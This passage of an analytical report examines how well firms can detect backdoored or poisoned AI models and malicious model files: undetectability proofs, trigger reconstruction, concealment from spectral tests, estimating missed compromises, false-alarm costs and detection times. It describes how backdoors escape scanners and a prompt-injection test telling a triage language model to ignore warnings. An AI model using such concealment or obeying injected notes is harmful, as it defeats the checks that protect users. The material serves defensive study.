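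The second construction withstands white-box tests, in which the tester has the weights and the training data. It applies to a type of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and never trained. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks like random noise but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of everything the layer computes, which reverses the model's answer. Telling these weights from weights drawn without a backdoor is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A version for a second type of one-layer network relies on a statistical problem called sparse PCA being hard to solve.

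These proofs rule out an efficient detector that works on every model an untrusted supplier might deliver. They do not show that any existing backdoor is undetectable, or that the white-box construction works in a large language model, where developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

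Other researchers have tried to extend it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes one extension to arbitrary networks as impractical, because it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very demanding way of scrambling a program to hide how it works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026) claims a stronger guarantee for deep networks, statistical undetectability, which normally means that even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

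A customer can reduce the risk from a compromised model without detecting the compromise. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, so that a tiny change to the input has little effect. The defence fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and can make larger changes unnoticed.

### What poisoning can and cannot hide

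The undetectable backdoors require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data cannot install a trigger that is easy to use but computationally infeasible for a defender to reconstruct.

The attacker chooses a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, labels a set of inputs by that rule, and trains the model on them. If the backdoor works, the model can tell triggers from other inputs even when it has not seen them before, so the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

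Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker kept secret part of the rule that decided which lists were triggers. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. The attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

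This result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko states is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor is present, so it does not show that scanners will find poisoned models. The defender in the proof has full access to the weights and already holds examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. An investigator might collect such examples after an incident, but a firm vetting a newly downloaded model has none. The proof also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key instead of relying on the labels alone.

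In a further experiment, Kaneko obtained the labels by running a trigger-search program on the backdoored model and checking which of the suggested inputs triggered the backdoor. The trigger was one to ten phrases that all had to appear together. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search program the attacker's reply, which a firm would not normally know.

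Poisoned backdoors can also escape a particular family of tests without any cryptography. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied spectral tests, which look for a direction in which small changes to the input have an unusually large effect on the model's error. A backdoor can create such a direction, pointing towards the trigger. In Granziol's main example, the size of the resulting signal is

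signal = (r² ÷ ℓ⁴) × E²

where E is how far the poison shifts the model's output, r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned training examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If E and ℓ are both 1, the signal is 0.25 when r is 0.5, but only 0.0025 when r is 0.05. The backdoor is just as effective in both cases, yet the second signal is a hundred times weaker and may disappear among the model's normal variations.

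The formula comes from kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. In Granziol's experiments with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks began to succeed at poisoning levels too low for the signal to appear, which agrees with the formula's main prediction. Another kind of test might still catch these backdoors, so this concealment is much weaker than the kind Goldwasser and colleagues proved.

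### The number of missed compromises

Even a firm that knew which attacks to expect would have trouble measuring its detection rate in use. Suppose the hypothetical firm uses its scanner's middle setting and finds nine compromised models in a year. Its detection rate was 90% if it received ten compromised models, but only 30% if it received 30. The firm's records would look much the same in both cases, with nine confirmed compromises and about 100 false alarms, because its staff investigate only the models that the scanner flags.

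Some missed compromises are discovered later, when a model does visible damage or another company reports the compromise. Counting these gives a lower limit on the number missed. The count overrepresents compromises that cause obvious harm and is least complete for recent months. Statistics on how long detection takes are also incomplete, because they can include only the compromises that somebody eventually found.

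A firm can learn about the compromises its scanner misses by planting some of its own, auditing models that the scanner passed, or comparing the findings of two detection methods.

### Planting known compromises

According to *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), software companies can insert security flaws into their own code to find out how many their testers catch. The hypothetical firm could similarly add 50 backdoored models to its download queue without telling the staff who handle the alarms. If the staff caught 45, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%.

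Planting compromised models in a firm's own systems tests more than a laboratory evaluation does, because it includes the firm's file formats and settings and shows whether staff act on an alarm or dismiss it as another false one. The firm must keep a record of every planted model and remove any that go undetected, since a forgotten one would be a real compromise.

The firm can plant only the kinds of compromise it knows how to make, so its test may overstate the detection rate. If the scanner catches 90% of the planted models but only 45% of the real ones, a firm that has found nine real compromises will conclude that it received 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10. It actually received 9 ÷ 0.45 = 20, so it missed 11 rather than one. Varying the planted models and having an outside team design them to evade the scanner both help, but neither can represent an attack that nobody on the defending side has thought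 of.

### Auditing a random sample of unflagged cases

A random audit avoids this problem because it examines models that real people uploaded. The firm picks at random some of the models its scanner passed and has specialists inspect them thoroughly. The share found to be compromised, multiplied by the total number of models passed, gives an estimate of how many the scanner missed.

When compromises are rare, the audit needs a very large sample. At its middle setting, the firm's scanner flags about 109 of 10,000 models and passes about 9,891, including one compromised model. An audit of 300 of the passed models has a 3% chance of including it. If the audit finds nothing, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of compromised models at about 1%, or nearly 100 of the models passed. Since the scanner caught nine compromised models, the audit result is consistent with a detection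 rate anywhere from about 8% to 100%.

To show with 95% confidence that it missed no more than nine, and therefore caught at least half, the firm would have to audit about 2,560 models and find none compromised. If each audit cost $500, the same as clearing a false alarm, the firm would spend $1.28 million, though thorough audits would probably cost more.

The firm could save effort by auditing a larger share of the models that scored just below the threshold and giving each finding there less weight in the estimate. This works well if most missed compromises have middling scores. In Microsoft's test, however, all five missed models scored near zero, so the firm would have been least likely to audit them.

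Auditors can also make mistakes, because they have no perfect test for a backdoor. An audit is a second detector that is slower and more expensive than the first. Any compromised model it misses is counted as clean, which makes the estimated detection rate too high. Audits are more practical for prompt injection, because a person can often see the planted instruction by reading a suspicious message but can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights.

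### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If half of the second group is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population. *Risky Business* (2019) notes that security researchers have used the same method to estimate the size of botnets, networks of computers that an attacker controls. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a version for software, in which one team looks for flaws and leaves them in place for a second team to find.

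Suppose a firm runs two independent detection methods on the same models and confirms every alarm by investigation. Method A finds 12 compromises and method B finds 10, with 6 in common.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 6 | 6 |
| Missed by A | 4 | Unknown |

Method A found 6 of the 10 compromises that B found, or 60%. If A is equally good at finding all the others, its 12 finds are 60% of the total, so the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the general rule, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. If the methods find n₁ and n₂ cases, with n₁₂ in common, then

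estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂ = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two methods together found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different compromises, so their combined detection rate is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. The unknown cell in the table, which counts the compromises neither method found, is about 4.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the methods had overlapped on five finds, the estimated total would have been 24 and the combined detection rate 71%. With an overlap of seven, the total would have been about 17 and the rate 88%.

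A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not help if both methods miss the same kinds of compromise. Suppose there were another 20 compromises that neither method can detect. The firm would get the same counts of 12, 10 and 6 and still estimate a total of 20 and a detection rate of 80%, although the true total would be 40 and the true rate 40%.

The estimate also goes wrong if some compromises are merely harder to find than others. Suppose 20 of the 40 are easy, so that each method finds 90% of them, and 20 are hard, so that each finds 10%. On average, each method finds 20 compromises, 18 easy and 2 hard, and 16.4 of these are found by both methods, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4, or about 24, so the methods appear to have found 97% of all compromises when they have found only 59%. Because both methods tend to find the same easy cases, the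 overlap is larger than it would be by chance. The formula divides by the overlap, so it underestimates the total and overstates the detection rate.

Detectors for language models probably have this problem. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT, which searches for an attacker's intended reply, both work best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. A firm that compared their findings would probably see a large overlap and conclude that it had missed little, even if both had failed to flag a dozen models that write insecure code.

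Methods that specialise in different kinds of compromise cause the opposite error, an overestimate. A scanner for malicious code in model files might find 12 compromises and a scanner for backdoors in weights might find 10, with only one in common. The formula would then give a total of 120, although there might be few beyond the 21 the scanners found.

With a third method, an analyst can check whether some pairs of methods overlap more than expected. But *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which applies the technique to counting cases of disease, points out that the cases no method finds are never observed. Three methods produce eight possible combinations of found and missed, and the analyst can observe only seven. Any estimate of the eighth depends on an assumption about how the methods are related, and the data cannot fully test that assumption.

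The same paper discusses using an "anchor stream" to correct for unrepresentative sources. The anchor stream is a source drawn as a random sample, which makes it independent of the others. The firm could audit a random sample of all its downloads, whether or not the scanner had flagged them, and calculate the share of compromises in the sample that the scanner had caught. This removes the bias from shared blind spots if the auditors make no mistakes. The auditors must also find enough compromises to calculate that share. If ten of 10,000 models are compromised, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average.

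## False alarms: how many there are and what they cost

A firm can count its false alarms more easily than its missed compromises, because its staff look into every alarm. When compromises are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate produces many more false alarms than real ones.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of alarms that point to real compromises. At the middle setting, the hypothetical firm catches 9 compromises and gets about 100 false alarms a year, so precision is 9 ÷ 109, or about 8%.

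The general formula uses the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b × d is the share of all cases that are caught compromises, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are false alarms. For the middle setting, these shares are 0.0009 and 0.00999.

| | Strict | Middle | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises caught per year | 7 | 9 | 9.7 |
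| False alarms per year | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Precision | 41% | 8% | 2% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging what an alarm means while ignoring how rare the event is. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 0.002% of records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and only about 2% at 0.1%.

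A better detection rate barely improves precision. In Axelsson's example, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. If the firm's scanner caught all ten compromised models instead of nine, its precision would rise from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47%. Half of the alarms would be real if the scanner wrongly flagged only nine of the 9,990 clean models, or about 0.09%.

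An alarm with a precision of 8% is still informative, because it raises the probability that a model is compromised about 80-fold, from 0.1% before the scan to 8%. This justifies investigating the model, but isn't enough on its own to accuse its publisher.

### A rate per case and a number per day

A scanner's false-positive rate of 1% sounds low and its two false alarms a week sound manageable, but 92% of its alarms are false, which sounds terrible. A firm needs the weekly count to plan staffing and the 92% figure to judge how seriously to take an alarm.

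The contrast is greater when a detector examines small units. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small pieces in which data travels over a network. He thought this rate might be optimistic for detectors of the time. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets an hour, so the detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 an hour, the organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

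This calculation treats every packet as a separate investigation. But one unusual connection may set off hundreds of alarms that an analyst can clear together, and Erbacher himself suggests removing duplicates. The workload therefore depends on the number of distinct causes, which a false-positive rate does not measure.

Erbacher also found that researchers use the term "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of clean cases that a detector flags, others the share of alarms that are false, and a few the share of attacks that the detector misses. At the firm's middle setting, these three rates are 1%, 92% and 10%. Axelsson defines the term in the first sense but also uses it in the second. A buyer who sees the term in a product description should therefore ask for the counts behind the rate.

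### Scanners for model files

When JFrog (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would scan the models on Hugging Face, it said that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" after a Pickle scan were harmless, which means the existing scanners had a precision below 4%. It also said that its own scanner eliminates 96% of the existing false positives. Suppose the existing scanners had flagged 1,000 models, 960 of them harmless. JFrog's scanner would clear all but about 38 of the 960. If it still flagged the 40 harmful models, its precision would be about 51%, up from 4%, but almost half of its alarms would still be false. JFrog was promoting its own product, so its claim about its own scanner needs independent confirmation.

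JFrog attributes many of the false alarms to getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands. Models in the popular YOLO family, which find objects in images, use it to rebuild one of their components. A scanner that looks only for the function's name flags both uses.

Qin and colleagues also manually inspected the 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, and found nothing malicious. This supports JFrog's first claim, although popular files may be less likely to be malicious than obscure ones. Three widely used scanners flagged all 21 files, so a user who tried another scanner would probably have got the same wrong answer.

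Qin and colleagues then compared those three scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. About 9% of the files were malicious, a far higher share than a firm would normally encounter. The last column of the table shows the precision each scanner would have with the same error rates if only 0.1% of files were malicious, as in the firm's example.

| Scanner | False-positive rate | Malicious files missed | Precision in the test | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
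|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | 93% | 12.5% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 67% | 1.8% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 8% | 0.1% |

Even DITTO would produce seven false alarms for every real one at the lower base rate. The firm would learn almost nothing from a Fickling alarm, because the scanner flags nearly every file. The rates cover only the files each scanner could read, and ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the files.

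Qin and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.966 for DITTO. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, and precision depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same scanner would have an F1 score of about 0.22.

Combining scanners can make false alarms more common. Hugging Face runs several and displays the most severe verdict. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, one demonstration attack received the label "unsafe" because a single scanner, Protect AI's, detected it. But JFrog's false alarm on harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer also became the final label, although Protect AI's scanner rated them only "suspicious". If four scanners each flagged 1% of clean files independently, this policy would flag 3.9% of them. Scanners that share the same faulty rule add fewer false alarms, but they also add little protection.

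### False alarms that come in batches

A detector may make more errors on some kinds of cases than on others. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested a detector that looks for poisoned images in training data. For each category of image, one part of the detector divides the network's activations into two groups, on the theory that poisoned images will form the smaller one. This method always finds two groups, even in clean data, so to avoid constant false alarms the detector flags the smaller group only if it contains no more than 35% of the category.

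Tamang trained five networks on the clean CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights, among other things. The detector flagged no images with three of the seeds, but with the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images (3.5% and 3.0%). It raised no false alarms on a set of clean chest X-rays with any of the five seeds.

Tamang has not established the cause but suggests that some networks separate natural subgroups within a category, such as near-duplicate images. The numbers fit this idea. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per category, so if all the flagged images in a run came from one category, they would make up 34.6% or 30.0% of it, just under the 35% limit.

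The false-positive rate averages 1.3% over the five runs, but no run came close to that figure. Each produced either no false alarms or at least 1,499. Five runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often a run goes wrong, even with 250,000 image checks. Two of the five went wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85% for the share of bad runs. A firm that automatically deleted every flagged image could lose a third of the images in a category in a bad run.

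### What one false alarm costs

The firm's figure of $500 for one false alarm could be made up as follows:

| Part | Assumption | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Three hours of a specialist's time at $90 an hour | $270 |
| Delayed use | One flagged model in four holds up a project, at a cost of $800 | $200 |
| Computing | Running the model on an isolated machine | $30 |
| Total | | $500 |

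At the middle setting, the firm's 100 false alarms would cost it about $50,000 a year, or about $5,550 for each compromise it catches.

Investigation time varies greatly with the kind of alarm. Erbacher uses a rate of 12 network alarms an hour, so each would take five minutes and cost $7.50 at the same hourly wage. A suspected backdoor takes much longer. If the specialist still has doubts after three hours, the firm may reject a harmless model, and it must then pay to find or train another.

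The cost of the delay depends on what the firm does while it investigates. A week's wait may cost nothing if staff can keep using an older model, but switching off a flagged model that is already answering customers could cost more in one afternoon than all the year's investigations. The average false alarm could therefore cost $500 even if a few cost far more, and a firm that has recorded only 20 or 30 may not have had one of the very expensive ones yet.

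The cost also depends on how many alarms share a cause. Once a specialist has worked out why one YOLO model sets off the scanner, clearing the next may take minutes. The firm could also add an exception for such models, but an attacker who learned of it could disguise a malicious file as a YOLO model.

### Wrongly blocked inputs

A filter for prompt injection often blocks suspicious messages automatically, because a service with a million messages a day can't have people check every alarm. This removes the cost of investigation, but users still bear the cost of having legitimate messages blocked. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the service would have 10,000 false alarms a day. If each wasted two minutes of a user's time, valued at $30 an hour, the total would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Little of this would appear in the service's own accounts, except through complaints and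 lost customers.

As with files in a repository, the rate per message understates how often users encounter false alarms. If the filter's errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless messages a day would have an 18% chance of having at least one blocked. An agent that read 50 harmless documents during a task would have a 39% chance of being interrupted. Keeping interruptions to 1% of such tasks would require a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per document.

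False alarms are unlikely to be independent, because some people's ordinary work resembles an attack. In an interview for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), someone who monitors networks for break-ins described a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. A prompt-injection filter could likewise repeatedly flag a teacher who writes about prompt injection or a security team that forwards suspicious emails to an assistant.

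False alarms can be much more common for some types of model than for others. PickleBall, a tool that loads Pickle model files but blocks any function not on an approved list, rejected 51 of 252 benign models in a test that Qin and colleagues cite. The test included 51 YOLO models, of which PickleBall rejected 36 (71%). It rejected 15 of the other 201 models (7%). The overall rate of 20% would therefore greatly understate the false alarms for a team that works mainly with YOLO. These figures are for model files, so they do not measure how often a filter blocks harmless text.

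### Reduced attention to later alarms

The $500 doesn't include the effect of a false alarm on how people handle the next alarm. If they come to expect false alarms, they may dismiss a real one without checking it properly, which security staff call alarm fatigue.

Alarm fatigue could easily be the largest cost of false alarms. At the middle setting, the firm's staff receive nine real alarms a year, and overlooking one leads to the same average loss as missing the compromise, $200,000. If fatigue made them dismiss one real alarm in ten, the expected loss would be 0.9 × $200,000, or $180,000 a year. Spread over 100 false alarms, that is $1,800 each, more than three times the direct cost of $500. Even if they dismissed only 3% of real alarms, the loss per false alarm would slightly exceed the direct cost.

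Nobody knows the true percentage for model scanners. Axelsson believed that operators would lose faith in a detector if half of its alarms were false, but he based this on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills because he knew of no experiments on intrusion detection. He also argued that low precision could lead operators to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. If he was right, the firm's two false alarms a week could be harmful despite the light workload.

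Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate, not a measured rate. The researchers found that most of the alarms people called false were "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly matched its rule but the activity was legitimate. An alert on a harmless model that uses getattr is an example. An earlier interview study found that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem. The findings may differ partly because people define false positives differently.

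The best-known case of an ignored alarm is the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a $1.6 million malware detector that Target had recently installed flagged the attackers' software. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malicious file automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, but one case is not enough to show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

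Alarm fatigue may also lead staff to quit. In a 2022 industry survey on cloud security reported by Security Magazine, 62% of respondents said alarm fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. This figure reflects respondents' opinions, and the survey did not compare workplaces with many and few false alarms.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six cases based on real alarms from that centre. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly.

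The study did not measure fatigue, and Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other centres. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that an investigation settles whether an alarm was real. Suppose the firm's staff correctly judged 83% of real alarms and 83% of false ones. They would recognise seven or eight of the nine compromised models and wrongly reject 17 harmless ones. Only about 30% of the rejected models would be compromised, and the firm would record 17 false alarms as successes.

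### Whether automated triage makes false alarms nearly free

Acting on every alarm is costly when most are false, but a firm that ignores its alarms gets no benefit from the detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes policies that set how long a firm waits before acting. Waiting makes sense if more evidence will arrive, but a downloaded model awaiting approval produces none, so the firm has to run a second check. One such check is automated triage, in which software examines each alarm and passes only the serious ones to a person.

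Some people argue that most false alarms are trivial and that software can dismiss them at almost no cost. In 2022, Erbacher objected that nobody had validated this argument.

DITTO provides a partial test because it works much like a simple scanner followed by triage. It first lists every function in a file that is not on an approved list. A language model then reads how the file uses those functions and decides whether the file is malicious. DITTO's false-positive rate is about 98% lower than PickleScan's, and it missed none of the malicious files. It takes 4.2 seconds per file against PickleScan's 0.2, so checking 10,000 files on a laptop would take about 12 hours instead of about half an hour. At $500 per false alarm and a base rate of 0.1%, PickleScan's false alarms would cost the firm about $1.4 million a year and DITTO's about $35,000, a saving that clearly justifies the extra computing.

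However, the result depends on the language model. When Qin and colleagues replaced DITTO's usual model with GPT-4.1-nano, false alarms fell from seven to three, but the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message, so GPT-4.1-nano might do better against harmful ones. Still, a firm that compared only false alarms would have preferred GPT-4.1-nano to the original model.

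Suppose the firm adds triage software to its middle setting, at $1 per alarm. The software dismisses 95 of the 100 false alarms, leaving five for people to investigate. The annual cost of false alarms falls from about $50,000 to about $2,600, or $26 per false alarm. Precision among the alarms that reach people rises from 8% to 64%, so investigators have more reason to take each one seriously.

These savings of about $47,000 a year are less than a quarter of the cost of one missed compromise. The triage software receives nine real alarms a year, and if it wrongly dismisses more than 2.6% of them, the firm will lose more than it saves. If it dismissed 26%, as DITTO did with GPT-4.1-nano, the firm would miss more than two extra compromises a year, at an expected cost of about $470,000.

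By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the firm would have to test the software on about 113 known compromises without missing any to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 2.6%. DITTO's perfect result on 92 files is not quite enough, since it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%.

This comparison assumes that people would recognise all nine compromises. If they misjudged 17% of real alarms, as the analysts at the European centre did across all their cases, the firm would already be missing one or two compromises a year at this stage. Triage could then pay for itself even with a higher error rate, provided that having fewer false alarms made people more accurate.

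An attacker can also try to deceive the triage software through prompt injection, because DITTO's language model reads material that the attacker wrote. Qin and colleagues hid a malicious command among more than 800 harmless steps and added a note telling the model to ignore all warnings. DITTO still identified the attack, but the researchers call these tests preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. In 7 of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs, the model contradicted itself by describing the file's behaviour as harmless and then calling the file malicious. The opposite error, describing the behaviour as malicious and then calling the file harmless, would let a compromised file through.

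The firm can check the software by having specialists examine some of the 95 alarms it dismissed. Examining all of them would cost about $47,500 and eliminate the savings. Examining ten would cost $5,000 but give only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any particular compromise the software wrongly dismissed. Planting known compromises among the alarms would be a cheaper test.

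## Time to detection and time to mitigation

A detector can catch a compromise too late to prevent harm. To measure the delay, an analyst has to choose the events that mark its start and end. Published figures use different events, so two of them can differ greatly without contradicting each other.

### The stages of an incident

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a language model's training data, and the hypothetical firm's scanner passes the model. The firm also monitors the answers of the models it uses, and the monitor eventually raises an alarm.

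| Day | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker's text enters the training data | Compromise |
| 60 | The developer releases the trained model | |
| 95 | The firm downloads it | |
| 110 | The trigger appears in a message and the model misbehaves | First observable sign |
| 114 | The monitor raises an alarm | Alarm |
| 117 | A specialist reproduces the misbehaviour | Confirmation |
| 118 | The firm takes the model offline | Containment |
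| 132 | A replacement passes the firm's tests | Repair |
| 135 | Customers can use the service again | Return to service |

Dwell time is the time from compromise to detection. For an ordinary break-in, Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026) describes it as the number of days an attacker is present before being detected. Mean time to detect is the average of this interval over many incidents, although some organisations start counting at the first observable sign. In the example, counting from the first sign instead of from compromise reduces the result from 114 days to four.

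Mean time to respond starts at the alarm and usually ends at containment, which took four days here. An organisation that counts until repair would report 18 days, and one that counts until the return to service would report 21. Time to mitigation ends at containment, because the model can't harm the firm after that.

The stages don't always come in this order. The firm could take every flagged model offline immediately and investigate afterwards, putting containment before confirmation. Its response time would fall almost to zero, but each false alarm would interrupt a service.

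The mean time to detect and the mean time to contain add up to the mean total time if both cover the same incidents. This doesn't generally hold for medians. Suppose three incidents take 1, 10 and 100 days to detect and then 50, 5 and 1 days to contain. The medians are 10 and 5 days, which add up to 15, but the total times are 51, 15 and 101 days, with a median of 51.

### When the clock starts for a backdoor

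A backdoor has no single moment of compromise, because months can pass between the poisoning and the first harm. The example gives four possible points from which to start measuring.

| Clock starts at | Days until the alarm | Days until containment |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 114 | 118 |
| Release | 54 | 58 |
| Download | 19 | 23 |
| First trigger | 4 | 8 |

When to start the clock depends on whose performance is being measured. The developer could have noticed the poisoned text on day 0, so its clock should start then. For a site that distributes models, the clock should start at release. The hypothetical firm could do nothing about the model before downloading it on day 95, so the fairest measure of its time to detection is 19 days, counted from the download. If its scanner had caught the model on arrival, its time to detection would have been zero, even though the backdoor was already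 95 days old.

Measuring from the first trigger gives the shortest time to mitigation and leaves out every backdoor that has not yet fired. It is still useful, because a backdoor does its damage when it fires. The firm could therefore report two times to mitigation, 23 days from download and eight days from the first trigger.

For prompt injection, timing starts when the model reads the planted instruction, and days are too coarse a unit. An agent may carry out the instruction within seconds, so an alarm at the end of its run comes too late to stop it. Conventional attackers have also become faster. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than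 eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection.

Investigators also need records to find the starting date. Kutscher describes malicious software called BRICKSTORM that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days. An investigator with 90 days of logs can't see how such an intrusion began, and would understate its dwell time by about 300 days if they dated it from the oldest suspicious record. The hypothetical firm would have a similar problem if it kept no record of which version of a model it downloaded and when. It would also need saved copies of the model's inputs and outputs to find the first trigger.

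### Why one figure is 14 days and another 247

Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. IBM's annual study of data breaches, which covers almost the same period, found that organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Both figures describe breaches in general, not compromised models. They differ in where the measurement ends, which statistic they use, and which incidents they cover.

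IBM's figure includes the time to contain a breach, while Mandiant's covers only the time to detect it. IBM's average consists of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. Without containment, the gap between the two figures falls from 233 days to 169, so the different end points account for a little over a quarter of the original gap.

A median is also much less sensitive than a mean to a few very long incidents. If five intrusions went unnoticed for 3, 8, 14, 90 and 800 days, the median would be 14 days and the mean 183. These invented numbers reproduce both published detection figures, so the choice of statistic could in principle account for the rest of the gap. How much it does explain is unknown without a mean for Mandiant's cases or a median for IBM's.

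The two populations differ as well. Mandiant's figures come from cases that its staff investigated. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's population as 602 data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Many breaches in such a study involve no attacker. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), human error caused 26% of the breaches and IT failures another 23%. Breaches caused by error don't explain why IBM's figure is longer, because insider errors took 213 days to resolve, against an average of 241 days for all breaches in the same report.

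A more likely explanation is that organisations call in a firm like Mandiant for emergencies, and some attackers cause one deliberately. Criminals who encrypt a company's files have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom. Mandiant reports that the attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of its ransomware cases and 14% of all its cases.

Detection time also depends on who notices the intrusion. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives a median of about nine days for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves and 25 days for those they learned about from someone outside. But the gap between the two studies remains even among internal discoveries. In IBM's 2025 report, security teams took an average of 172 days to find a breach themselves.

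Mandiant and IBM also collect their data differently. Mandiant's investigators examine the affected systems, while IBM's researchers interview people who know about the breach. IBM warns that its sample is not scientific and that confidence intervals and margins of error cannot be applied to its results. It also studies different organisations each year, so the rise from 241 to 247 days between its last two reports could reflect the change in organisations rather than slower detection.

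Neither figure is a good forecast for a backdoored model, but some of the subgroups are more comparable. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, which makes it more like espionage than ransomware. Mandiant's median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities. Supplier compromises are also similar, because the victim receives the attacker's work from a source it trusts. IBM's 2025 report gives an average of 267 days for these (196 to identify and 71 to contain), the longest of any breach type it listed. Cycode (2026), which sells software security, quotes 258 days from the 2026 edition.

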